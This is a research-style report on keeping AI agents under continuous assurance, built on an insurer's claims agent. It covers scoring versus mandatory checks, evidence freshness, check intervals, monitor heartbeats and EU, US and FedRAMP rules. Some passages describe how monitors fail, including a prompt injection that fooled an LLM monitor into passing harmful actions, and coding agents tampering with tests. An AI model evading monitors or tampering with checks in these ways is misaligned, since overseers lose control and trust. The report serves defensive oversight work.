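disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Eight good results and two bad ones give a belief of 0.67, with 0.17 each for disbelief and uncertainty. Uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate.

With this formula alone, a new failure would barely change belief after a long good record. One wrong payment after 300,000 correct ones would lower it by about three millionths. Herd and Heinemann therefore added a penalty that moves belief directly to disbelief whenever the latest ten video frames include a violation. In their simulations, belief in the claim fell immediately and recovered slowly. They deliberately departed from ordinary Bayesian updating to get this quick response, so the result should not be read as the probability that the claim is true.

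The method's reliability depends on its indicators. In this test, a frame counts as bad if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Before deployment, the detector found about 96% of cones. If it later missed four in every ten, no frame would count as bad, and belief in the claim would keep rising. The simulator also provides every cone's position, whereas the insurer may wait weeks to learn whether a garage did the work.

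*Accountable partial understanding* (October 2026) argues that assurance arguments for AI agents remain among the most important tools, but that agents can change too quickly for people to maintain the arguments by hand. The arguments should therefore track who delegated which authority, which assumptions have changed and which events invalidate the argument. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (October 2026) proposes a ledger in which evidence from one deployment never counts towards another, so a second insurer using the same agent would start with no evidence. This rule is stricter than the methods for carrying evidence over to new conditions.

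### Adding everything into a score

A simpler way to get one status is to weight the results and add them up. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose this for AI agents. Each test produces passes and fails, and software combines the success rates, level by level, into a score for the overall claim. In their running example, a score of at least 0.90 is green, 0.80 to 0.90 is amber, and anything lower red.

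The example includes a daily check for drift, which must pass 95% of the time. Over 20 days it fails twice, a pass rate of 90%. The check misses its target, so the system logs an exception that somebody must fix. But the overall claim needs only 0.90, so its status is green.

Compensation can hide much worse results. If the insurer's agent had ten equally weighted claims, it could score zero on hidden instructions and full marks on the rest, and its total of 0.90 would still be green. Lupo and colleagues could reply that the exception would be on record. The insurer could find it there because it can see all the results, but a bank that receives only the colour could not.

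The choice of formula can greatly affect the result. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) used five different rules to rate the strength of the assurance behind 143 items that had already passed a conformity check in a test case. Depending on the rule, between 32 and 66 of the items counted as high-assurance, even though the evidence and underlying scores stayed the same.

Averaging makes sense when several measurements estimate the same thing. If three clerks each review a sample of the same week's payments, the insurer should pool their results, because an unlucky sample can make one clerk's figure too high. But the agent's accuracy on ordinary estimates is no evidence that it resists hidden instructions, so high accuracy shouldn't offset a bad result on hidden instructions.

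### A test of scores against mandatory checks

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compares a weighted score with a strict rule that every mandatory check must pass. The strict rule is part of a proposed "runtime assurance contract", which sets out how evidence changes what an agent may do next. If a mandatory check fails or returns no result, the agent can't act, however good the other results are. The contract applies to single actions, not to an agent's overall status, but the problem of combining results is the same.

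The test involved a coding agent that tries to change files. One detector looks for changes outside the permitted folders, another for passwords and other secrets, and a third for tampering with the software's tests. Zabolotnii constructed 174 cases, 87 faulty and 87 harmless. The right response was to block 63 of the faulty changes and send the other 24 to a person.

The score weighted the three detectors at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and a total of 0.6 or more blocked a change. These settings come from an introductory example in a software vendor's documentation. Zabolotnii also searched for the settings that would have worked best in hindsight.

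| Rule | Let through, of 63 to block | Let through, of 24 to send to a person | Refused, of 87 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score with the example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The zeros for the strict rule need some caution because they came after Zabolotnii improved the detectors and ran the same cases again. On the first run, the rule let through 7 of the 24 changes that needed a person. An earlier version of the paper reported 280 cases, but most were near-copies of one another, so Zabolotnii rebuilt the set.

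### Why the two rules sometimes agree

In this test, each detector either fires or doesn't, so the possible scores are easy to list.

| Detectors that fire | Score | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.25 | Every check must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Tests | 0.25 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Secrets | 0.30 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Folders | 0.45 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
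| Secrets and tests | 0.55 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Folders and tests | 0.70 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

At a threshold of 0.6, no single detector can stop a change, and neither can the secrets and tests detectors together. At 0.25, any one detector is enough, so the score and the strict rule lead to the same decisions. At 0.26, a change that sets off only the tests detector would score 0.25 and get through.

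Zabolotnii proves this in general. If τ is the threshold and *w* stands for the weights, the two rules agree on every case exactly when:

0 < τ ≤ the smallest *w*

The proof assumes that the weights are positive, that both rules read the same detectors, that each detector gives a yes or no, and that each one fires alone in at least one case. Under these assumptions, a weighted score matches the strict rule only when its settings prevent a good result from offsetting a bad one. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, and 30 met this condition.

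The result doesn't cover detectors that report probabilities, but compensation can cause problems with them too. In the vendor's example, a message that is 85% likely to be asking for a password adds only 0.38 to the score, so it passes unless something else looks wrong. Another guide from the same vendor sets a separate threshold for each hazard.

Zabolotnii also cites a research deployment in which a language model monitored an agent by scoring each action for danger, and a score of 3 or more out of 10 paused the action until a person decided whether to allow it. When the researchers added a fake user message to the text the monitor read, the average score for a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score was low enough to let the action through. The same attack could work on a mandatory check that read the same text, so at least one check should use a source the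 attacker can't write to, such as the bank's ledger.

### The price of being strict

Mandatory checks can also fail by mistake, and under a strict rule a single false alarm is enough to remove the agent's current status. Suppose the insurer had 20 mandatory checks, and each had a 1% chance of failing by mistake in any given week. If the mistakes were independent, the agent would wrongly lose its current status in about 18% of weeks, or nine or ten times a year. The bank might soon start to ignore the changes. Zabolotnii's study doesn't measure the practical effects of wrongful refusals.

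This is a good reason to make checks mandatory only for the few claims that the agent's permissions depend on. The insurer can still use a score to decide what to investigate first. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, which would keep the status from changing back and forth. That would suit a slow rise in small overpayments, but the insurer should act after a single confirmed theft.

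Zabolotnii's other tests show no advantage for the contract itself. In 24 invented episodes of merging code, with 72 attempted actions, the contract's results always matched the labels that two language models had assigned. So did the results of a separately written system that tracked the same approvals, expiry dates and reviewers. Any careful implementation of the same policy may therefore do as well.

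### Faults that no detector sees

Zabolotnii had written both the original cases and the checks, so the paper includes a second set of cases from a different author. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote these 124 cases after seeing only the policy and a short public description of the checks. Of the 124, 79 were faulty. The strict rule and the tuned score let through the same 35 faulty cases, and the score with the example settings let through 78.

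Some of the 35 were arguably not failures. Two came from a quirk of the test setup, 11 contained obvious placeholder passwords that the detector is designed to ignore, and 6 weakened tests in a way the detectors weren't meant to catch. With these set aside or corrected, the strict rule let through 16 of 62, about a quarter. The 16 included passwords inside web addresses and settings that quietly switched off whole groups of tests.

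No rule for combining results could have stopped those 16. If no detector fires, every mandatory check passes and the weighted score is zero, below any positive threshold. The same would happen if a garage billed the insurer for repairs it never did. The estimate would match the policy and the agreed prices and contain no hidden text, so the agent's status would stay current under either rule.

Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One flags any loss that occurs although no lower-level indicator showed a breach. To use it, the insurer would record which checks each confirmed wrong payment had passed. If a payment passed every check but the customer then complains that the garage never replaced the windscreen, the insurer learns that it lacks a check for work not done, but only after it has paid.

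## How recent must the evidence be?

Even well-chosen checks can produce a wrong status if their results are out of date. The insurer therefore needs a freshness limit, the maximum age at which it may still rely on a piece of evidence or a copy of a status. No agreed method exists for setting one. A participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and they list how often to monitor among their open questions.

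### Valid evidence and applicable evidence

Suppose the supplier tested the claims agent against hidden text yesterday and replaced its model this morning. The test report is one day old, but the model it describes no longer handles any payments. The bank's last test of its payment limit is better evidence, even though it is 11 months old, because the bank hasn't changed the software that enforces the limit since then.

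Shajari puts this distinction formally. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if both of these hold:

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ is the state of the agent and its surroundings at that time. Evidence is applicable if that state still meets the conditions under which the evidence can support the claim. In one of Shajari's examples, an agent that modifies its own harness moves from version 17 to version 18. The evaluation of version 17 stays valid, but it doesn't apply to version 18 if the change affected something the evaluation relied on. It may still apply if its stated scope covers changes of that kind.

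Even strong evidence can stop applying. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory for coding agents that grades each stored fact on how well the evidence supports it and, separately, on whether its source has since changed. If the source has changed, the software won't use even a proven fact, and it lists what needs to be rebuilt.

The age of evidence in days is a poor guide to whether it still applies. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that no single discount for age fits all evidence, because a new model may barely change performance on one task and greatly improve it on another. Findings about people and workflows may last longer than findings about accuracy, so a measurement of how often the insurer's clerks overlook errors could remain useful through several changes of model. According to *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), evidence often loses its value abruptly, for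 example when regulations change. It suggests that evidence about a stable classifier, a model that only sorts things into categories, might hold for years, while an agent in a shifting market might need recertification within weeks. These periods are rough illustrations.

### Three triggers for renewal

The insurer can renew its evidence after a set time, after a listed event or after a set number of actions.

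| Trigger | For the claims agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Retest every 30 days | A change the day after a test, or a surge in payments |
| Listed event | Retest when the model changes | Changes that nobody listed or recorded |
| Number of actions | Recheck after every 2,500 payments | Changes while the agent is idle, and the size of each payment |

Elapsed time is the simplest trigger, and it works even when nobody knows that anything has changed. A monthly retest gives the insurer a chance to catch a model update that the supplier never announced. But it takes no account of how busy the agent is. A daily check covers 5,000 payments on an ordinary day and 15,000 after the hailstorm. Time limits can at least vary with risk. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent may hold a temporary permission to read for 60 minutes, but a permission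 to write for only 20. (The next section covers the intervals that laws and certification schemes set.)

If a firm lists the events that require a retest, it can test again as soon as something relevant changes. Medical laboratories do this when they check their instruments. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* advises them to list critical events, such as a calibration, a repair or a new batch of reagents, and to use the list to decide when a series of tests ends. This works only if somebody foresaw the event and something records it. Small changes can also add up, and 30 harmless edits to a prompt can produce a rather different agent. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for matching changes to evidence, but it doesn't model this accumulation and leaves firms to set their own limit on the total.

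Measuring recency in actions rather than time accounts for how fast the agent works. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) studied how many unauthorised actions an agent can take after its permission is withdrawn but before its credentials expire. If the credentials last for a fixed time, the number can reach the agent's speed multiplied by that time. If they last for *n* actions, the number can't exceed *n*, however fast the agent works. In a simulation with 100 actions per time step, credentials that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions, and credentials that lasted 50 actions allowed 50. In a slower banking simulation, the two kinds of limit did about equally well, with averages of 30 and 32.

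Parakhin tested only simulated agents, at most ten at a time, and notes that a count limits the number of actions but not their impact. An attacker could choose the most harmful actions. A count also doesn't increase while the agent is idle, so if the supplier replaces the model over a weekend when the agent is inactive, the first payments on Monday will rely on evidence about the old model.

Laboratories can also convert a limit on the number of samples into a time limit. The scheme in *Risk-based redesign of internal quality control procedures for emergency immunoassays* allows up to 1,000 patient samples between quality checks for the most reliable tests and 45 for the least reliable. Each laboratory divides that number by its daily volume to get an interval in days. The insurer would reach 2,500 payments in 12 hours on an ordinary day and in four hours after the hailstorm.

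Since each trigger misses something different, it makes sense to use all three and renew the evidence at whichever comes first.

### How a change selects the tests to rerun

Retesting everything after every change would be wasteful. Levy and Berger's continuous-assurance framework, from July 2026, offers a way to choose what to retest. They designed it for firms where employees with no training in reliability engineering build the agents.

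It starts with a dependency map, a list of everything the agent needs in order to work, such as its model, prompts, tools, data sources and permissions. Next comes a readiness contract, which sets the minimum observable conditions for treating the agent as ready. Levy and Berger give the example of an agent that extracts information from technical documents. Its contract has five conditions:

1. The agent can reach its source documents and search index.
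2. Typical queries return current and relevant material.
3. The tools run and return the expected fields.
4. The output has the required structure.
5. The agent has a valid owner, and there is a route for escalating problems.

Software then checks these conditions on a schedule and after any relevant change. If a condition fails, nobody should treat the agent as fully ready, even though its next answer may still be right.

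With a map and a contract, the insurer could decide in advance what each change to the claims agent would require:

| What changed | Tests to rerun | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| The tool that looks up the price of spare parts | Call the tool and check the fields it returns; repeat sample estimates that include parts | Tests of the bank's payment limit |
| The agent's login at the bank | Confirm that the login works and has the right limits | Accuracy on sample estimates |
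| The model | Sample estimates, hidden-text attacks and output format | Tests of the bank's payment limit |
| The employee responsible for the agent | Confirm that the successor receives the alerts | All tests of the agent's behaviour |

Shajari's proposal uses a similar map and adds a second step. Following the links from a changed component identifies the evidence that the change might affect, and a further evaluation establishes whether it does. A small configuration change may matter far more than a large market movement that no evidence depended on.

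Srivastava grades the response by the size of the change and by how much the evidence depends on the changed component:

| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the agent's existing permissions until a deadline, but it can't justify new ones. "Invalid" here is closer to what Shajari calls inapplicable, since the original test may have been sound. In a worked example with an invented refund agent, a major model change made one of four pieces of evidence invalid, while one needed a retest, one needed review, and the fourth was unaffected. Srivastava presents the grades as illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested them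 on a real agent.

All these methods depend on a complete map of dependencies. If the insurer forgot to record that the hidden-text tests depend on the software that reads PDFs, these methods would miss those tests when that software is updated. Srivastava's rule is to retest evidence with no recorded dependencies after any change bigger than a patch. That is safer than assuming the evidence is unaffected, but it doesn't help when a list of dependencies exists and one entry is missing. The map should also include the checking software, because it can drift like the agents it examines.

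### A freshness limit from a tolerable loss

The insurer needs to check regularly for faults that trigger no event, and it can set the interval based on the loss it is willing to accept. Suppose a fault makes 1% of the claims agent's payments wrong.

1. The agent makes 50 wrong payments a day, averaging $400 each, so the insurer loses about $20,000 a day.
2. The insurer decides that it can tolerate a loss of $10,000 from one fault. If payments are spread evenly over day and night, the fault takes 12 hours to cost that much.
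3. After a check finds something, analysis takes an hour.
4. The bank may go on using an outdated status for up to four hours, for reasons that a later section explains.
5. That leaves seven hours, so the checks must run at least every seven hours.

In general:

longest gap between checks = (tolerable loss / loss per hour) − analysis time − delivery time

In the worst case, the fault begins just after the 9 a.m. check. The next check finds it at 4 p.m., the analysis ends at 5 p.m., and the bank learns of the new status at 9 p.m., 12 hours after the fault began.

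The answer depends heavily on the fault the insurer has in mind:

| Fault | Loss per day | Time to lose $10,000 | Longest gap between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of payments wrong | $2,000 | 5 days | 115 hours |
| 1% wrong | $20,000 | 12 hours | 7 hours |
| 1% wrong, with three times the payments | $60,000 | 4 hours | None is short enough |
| Every payment wrong | $2 million | 7 minutes | None is short enough |

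In the last two rows, analysis and delivery alone take longer than the insurer has, so more frequent checks can't solve the problem. The bank can solve it by enforcing a limit itself. If it stopped after every 2,500 payments and accepted more only after a passed check, a 1% fault would cost about $10,000 at any payment rate. For the worst faults, the insurer would need far fewer payments between checks or an hourly cap on the money that can leave.

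### Allowing for checks that miss the fault

The seven-hour figure assumes that a check always finds the fault. If a clerk reviews a random sample of 100 payments and 1% of payments are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The fault would continue until the next check more than a third of the time. Srivastava gives the same figure and calculates that a 95% chance of catching the fault requires a sample of 299 payments. If the clerks overlook one in five wrong payments, they need a sample of 373 for the same chance.

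They should also spread the reviews over the whole seven hours. If they instead drew all 299 at once from the past seven hours' payments, and the fault had begun halfway through, only 0.5% of those payments would be wrong. The clerks would then find the fault 78% of the time, and if they missed it, the next check would come too late to keep the loss under $10,000.

Reviewing 299 payments every seven hours means about 1,025 reviews a day, or about 85 hours of work at five minutes each. If the insurer did 200 reviews a day, it would take about 36 hours to reach 299, and the loss after analysis and delivery would be about $34,000. The insurer could openly accept that figure, which seems better than claiming a $10,000 limit its checks can't support.

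An automatic monitor can save the clerks much of the work. Suppose it catches 49% of wrong payments and flags 5% of correct ones, the rates assumed earlier. During a fault that makes 1% of payments wrong, about 9% of its alarms would be real, so the clerks would need to check only 32 alarms to have a 95% chance of finding a wrong payment. That many alarms would arrive in under three hours. The insurer would still need some random reviews for faults that the monitor can't detect.

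### When the monitor goes silent

Suppose the monitor emails the clerks whenever it finds a problem, and no email has arrived since Tuesday. The agent may be working properly. But the monitor may have crashed or lost access to the log, or it may be sending alerts to someone who has left the company. The clerks can't tell which from the lack of email, so the status should be "unknown" until they find out. Srivastava has a similar rule that if nobody monitors something, the absence of a signal from it leaves a claim unresolved and never counts as evidence of safety.

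A heartbeat is a short message that the monitor sends at fixed intervals whether or not it has found anything, so a missing one suggests that the monitor has stopped working. If the insurer expects one every 15 minutes and changes the status after two fail to arrive, a crashed monitor goes unnoticed for about half an hour at most. Permissions can also depend on heartbeats. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that requiring a regular heartbeat to renew credentials limits how long an agent can keep its authority after losing the software that controls it.

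A heartbeat message with no details shows only that the sender is running. A monitor that had lost access to the log could report "no problems found" every 15 minutes for a week. The message would be more useful if it included the number of payments the monitor had read, the time of the latest one, and whether the monitor had detected a wrong payment the insurer had planted as a test. If the monitor had read 40 payments in an hour when the bank's ledger listed 208, someone should investigate.

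*Estimation of the Optimal Statistical Quality Control Sampling Time Intervals* describes a US recommendation that let laboratories cut some outside checks from daily to monthly, after a trial period, if the instrument had a built-in monitor. The monitor was supposed to detect critical failures, but the paper points out that it can't do so if it has failed too. The insurer should likewise reduce its random reviews only if it would notice that the monitor had failed.

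The bank faces the same problem with its copy of the status. Under Shajari's design, if the software that enforces permissions can't confirm a current status within its freshness limit, it must fail closed, by refusing the action or requesting a complete new authorisation.

### Actions that no interval can cover

An agent can take at least one action in any gap between checks. This is tolerable for the claims agent because no payment can exceed $2,000. If the insurer also let the agent settle injury claims of up to $5 million, one wrong settlement could cost 500 times the tolerable loss, so the formula would allow no gap.

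Unlike lost money, which can sometimes be recovered, a disclosure is permanent. If the agent emails a customer's medical report to the wrong garage, changing the agent's status a minute later won't help the customer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that withdrawing access cannot recall information a recipient already has, and that no compensating action can undo the disclosure.

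Actions like these need a check before they take effect. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* describes bracketed quality control, in which some of these laboratories hold back patients' results until the next scheduled check passes. The insurer could likewise hold each batch of payments until the clerks had reviewed a sample of it. Garages would wait a few hours longer for their money, but if the sample revealed a fault, the insurer could correct the payments before sending them.

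Sampling wouldn't protect the insurer from a single disastrous payment, though. The agent makes about 1,460 payments in seven hours, so a sample of 299 has only a one-in-five chance of including any given payment. A person should check a $5 million settlement before the insurer pays it.

### Why not check constantly?

Levy and Berger warn that frequent checks add cost, delay and noise, and they recommend stricter checks only for agents that do more important work.

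More frequent checks produce more false alarms. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of raising one. A check every seven hours would produce about one false alarm a month, while a check every five minutes would produce nearly three a day. If the bank stopped payments for the hour it takes to analyze each alarm, about 600 payments a day would be delayed unnecessarily. The extra checks would also add little, because the agent makes only about 17 payments in five minutes.

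Srivastava suggests a much slower default schedule. For the highest-priority pathways, it consists of a daily check of automated signals, a weekly human review and a monthly test of the safeguards. These defaults don't come from data, and Srivastava allows for near-real-time signals where speed matters. A daily check alone would be too slow for the claims agent, since a 1% fault could cost about $24,000 before the bank acted.

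Loss-based intervals may also be hard to introduce. According to *Analytical Sigma metrics*, laboratories set the frequency of their checks by rule of thumb, often once a day, until Curt Parvin published a model in 2008 that based the frequency on patient risk. The model was little known and mostly impractical for years, until other researchers turned its equations into charts. *Internal quality control* reports a 2017 survey in which only 14% of laboratories set the frequency by patient risk and 9% by number of patients, while 49% checked once a day. By 2021, the once-a-day share had risen to 54%.

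The insurer can also reduce the work by shortening the other delays in the formula. If the bank received a changed status within one hour instead of four, the gap between checks could grow from seven hours to ten without raising the tolerable loss. The clerks would then review about 720 payments a day instead of 1,025, saving about 25 hours of work daily.

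## What intervals and deadlines do laws and certification schemes set?

The insurer calculated its seven-hour interval from a loss it was willing to accept. Lawmakers and certifiers, who have to write one rule for many different systems, tend to set intervals in months or require "continuous" monitoring without giving a number.

### Which agents does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its duties to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device, or because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or education. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It doesn't include motor claims, so the claims agent is probably not high-risk, and the duties described below wouldn't apply to it.

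A supplier that sells an insurer an agent for pricing life insurance must assess the agent against the AI Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the supplier does this assessment itself, without an outside body, for every use listed in the Act except biometrics. If an outside body issues a certificate, Article 44 limits its validity to four years for listed uses and five for regulated products.

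### Logs, monitoring and the duty to stop

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. The supplier and the operator (the Act's "provider" and "deployer") must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. This rule would help victims who hear about an incident late. For example, it would have given the Philadelphia police about 100 days to ask for logs, instead of the nine they had left.

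The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the operator's other duties. The insurer must monitor the pricing agent according to the supplier's instructions. If it has reason to think that normal use could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the system. Suspension is the Act's fastest safeguard, but it depends on someone at the insurer judging that there is a risk, and it stops the whole system instead of narrowing what the agent may do. A financial institution can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to it under financial services law, so the insurer might not need to change much.

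Suppliers have a broader duty called post-market monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, they must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate its "continuous compliance". Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The Act sets no interval for any of this. Suppliers write their own monitoring plans, which must be proportionate to the risks, so they could presumably justify either weekly or quarterly checks. ETSI's specification also leaves the frequency to whoever applies it.

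The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template, partly to let suppliers fit their monitoring to their own organisation.

According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, if the supplier has reason to think the pricing agent breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent, and inform the insurer. Cutting the agent's permissions so that it could still suggest prices but no longer set them might count as a correction, but the Act doesn't require that particular remedy.

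### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives suppliers these deadlines for reporting one to the authorities:

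| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A person died | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

These deadlines are maximums. In the ordinary 15-day case, the supplier must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or probably did. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the supplier and the authority both used all the time allowed, 22 days would pass, and an agent as busy as the claims agent would take another 110,000 actions unless the insurer or the supplier stopped it sooner.

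The clock starts when the supplier or, where applicable, the operator becomes aware of the incident, so slow detection doesn't count against anyone. Like aviation's ten-day limit, a 15-day limit would have caught OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case but not Anthropic's in the Philadelphia one. (Both cases happened outside the EU, and they might not have met the Act's definition anyway.)

Until the supplier has informed the authorities, the Act also bars it from investigating in ways that alter the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is difficult when an agent's memory changes every day or another company can update its underlying model without notice. The supplier would have to save the agent's prompt, tools and memory immediately, and may be unable to save the model.

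Under the EU AI Act, an operator that can't reach the supplier must report the incident itself. The European Commission's draft guidance treats a supplier as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, and the Commission opened a consultation on the draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

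### When do the EU duties begin?

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed much of this. The duties in Chapter III of the Act on logging, operators' monitoring and corrective action now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including the pricing agent, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus didn't postpone Chapter IX, which covers post-market monitoring and incident reporting. A widely used online edition of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, therefore dates incident reporting from 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reads both duties as applying since that date even to AI in regulated products, for which the original Act had allowed until August 2027. On that reading, the Omnibus brought both duties forward by a year for suppliers of these products,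 although it was meant to give suppliers more time.

The earlier date may have little practical effect, because the article that defines "high-risk" is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that. A supplier that launched the pricing agent this month could argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027, and perhaps not after that either. If a new model counts as a significant change, an agent that gets one every month would lose the exemption almost at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

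### What do US laws require?

The two main state laws are aimed at companies that train the largest AI models. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives these developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the largest developers must also send the office a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

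New York's RAISE Act covers similar companies and gives them 72 hours to report. Amendments in early 2026 set its start date at 1 January 2027. Neither law would help the bank much, because the supplier built the claims agent on another company's model, and a wrong payment to a garage is far less serious than a critical safety incident.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' own "high-impact" uses of AI, such as decisions about people's benefits. Agencies must test such a system before use, monitor it afterwards with periodic human review, and stop using it if it doesn't meet the memorandum's minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum sets no interval for the reviews and doesn't bind private firms. The October 2026 key practices on incidents are voluntary.

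The shortest deadline in the insurer's arrangement comes from a general computer-security rule, not an AI rule. Since 2022, US banking regulators have required banks to report a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that it occurred. The rule could apply if a criminal used the claims agent to disrupt the bank's payment system, but five wrong payments a day wouldn't trigger it.

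### FedRAMP's recurring evidence

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, is the closest working model of an approval that depends on recurring evidence. Federal agencies use it when they buy services such as email and data storage from private companies. It certifies the security of the service, not the behaviour of agents running on it, so a certified service could host an agent that pays the wrong garages.

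Providers can take either of two FedRAMP routes. The older one, Rev5, is based on a long catalogue of NIST security controls, while the newer one, 20x, relies more on automated checks. In June 2026 FedRAMP combined the rules for both into the Consolidated Rules for 2026. It had criticised its own earlier "continuous monitoring" as effectively just periodic vulnerability scans, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

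FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) sets out the new cycle:

1. Every three months, the provider sends a report to the agencies that use its service. The report covers changes since the last one and changes planned for at least the next three months. For most services, it also lists the vulnerabilities the provider has decided to accept.
2. The report describes any reportable incidents and the lessons learned, or states that there were none.
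3. The provider publishes the date of its next report.
4. It holds a meeting where agencies can ask questions, ideally between three and ten business days after the report. FedRAMP requires this meeting for some classes of service and recommends it for others.
5. Each agency must review the report and consider whether the changes affect the risk it agreed to accept.

Publishing the next date lets an agency see when a report is late. The explicit statement about incidents means agencies don't have to interpret silence, which was the problem with the monitor that sent no emails. The last step leaves the decision with each agency.

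FedRAMP also runs a quarterly "security inbox test" to check whether providers can be reached in an emergency, and publishes the outcome. A similar test might have exposed the problem with Australia's public mailbox before OpenAI wrote to it.

The new reports are less frequent than the old ones. A FedRAMP preview from May 2026 describes a move away from document-heavy monthly submissions. However, automated checks continue between reports on the 20x route. The pilot version of FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* tells providers to keep validating their security measures, and an earlier FedRAMP draft let each provider document its own cycles for doing so. To keep their authorisation, providers also need regular assessments of whether the checking programme works.

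A three-month reporting cycle would be far too slow as the only safeguard on the claims agent. The agent makes about 455,000 payments in that time, and a fault that made 1% of them wrong would cost roughly $1.8 million before the next report. FedRAMP also has separate timelines for incidents, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as compressed for the most severe ones. But a fault that nobody recognised as an incident could go unreported for three months.

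### What happens when a cloud provider falls behind?

Since July 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has included the status "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)". Product pages also show whether a provider is under a corrective action plan, and its certification history. This is similar to the "weakened" status in this report, because the service stays certified but every agency can see that something is wrong. FedRAMP's older guidance also allowed it to suspend and then revoke a certification. None of these steps automatically reduces what the service can do in an agency's systems, so each agency has to decide that for itself.

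Most providers don't have to follow the new reporting cycle yet:

| Route | Required for new certifications | Required to keep a certification | Grace period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20x | 4 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | At the first independent assessment started after 1 January 2027 |
| Rev5 | 1 January 2027 | 2 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |

A FedRAMP proposal would have let Rev5 providers choose between the new cycle and the traditional one. Providers that followed neither would have faced corrective action from 1 January 2027.

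FedRAMP granted the first full 20x certification at Class C, the second highest of its four main classes, only in November 2026. It therefore has very little experience of handling providers on this newer route that miss their reports, and for now the model is more useful for its design than for its results.

### AIUC-1 and its conflicts of interest

AIUC-1 certifies AI agents, so it is more relevant to the claims agent than a cloud certificate is. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Its more than 50 controls cover risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. An outside auditor examines the evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between audits, according to the security executive Lenny Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

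Quarterly testing is frequent for a certification scheme, but if the supplier changes the agent's model every month, the retests will cover only about one version in three. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a bank that wants newer evidence has to ask for the latest retest. It should also ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and the supplier decides what to submit.

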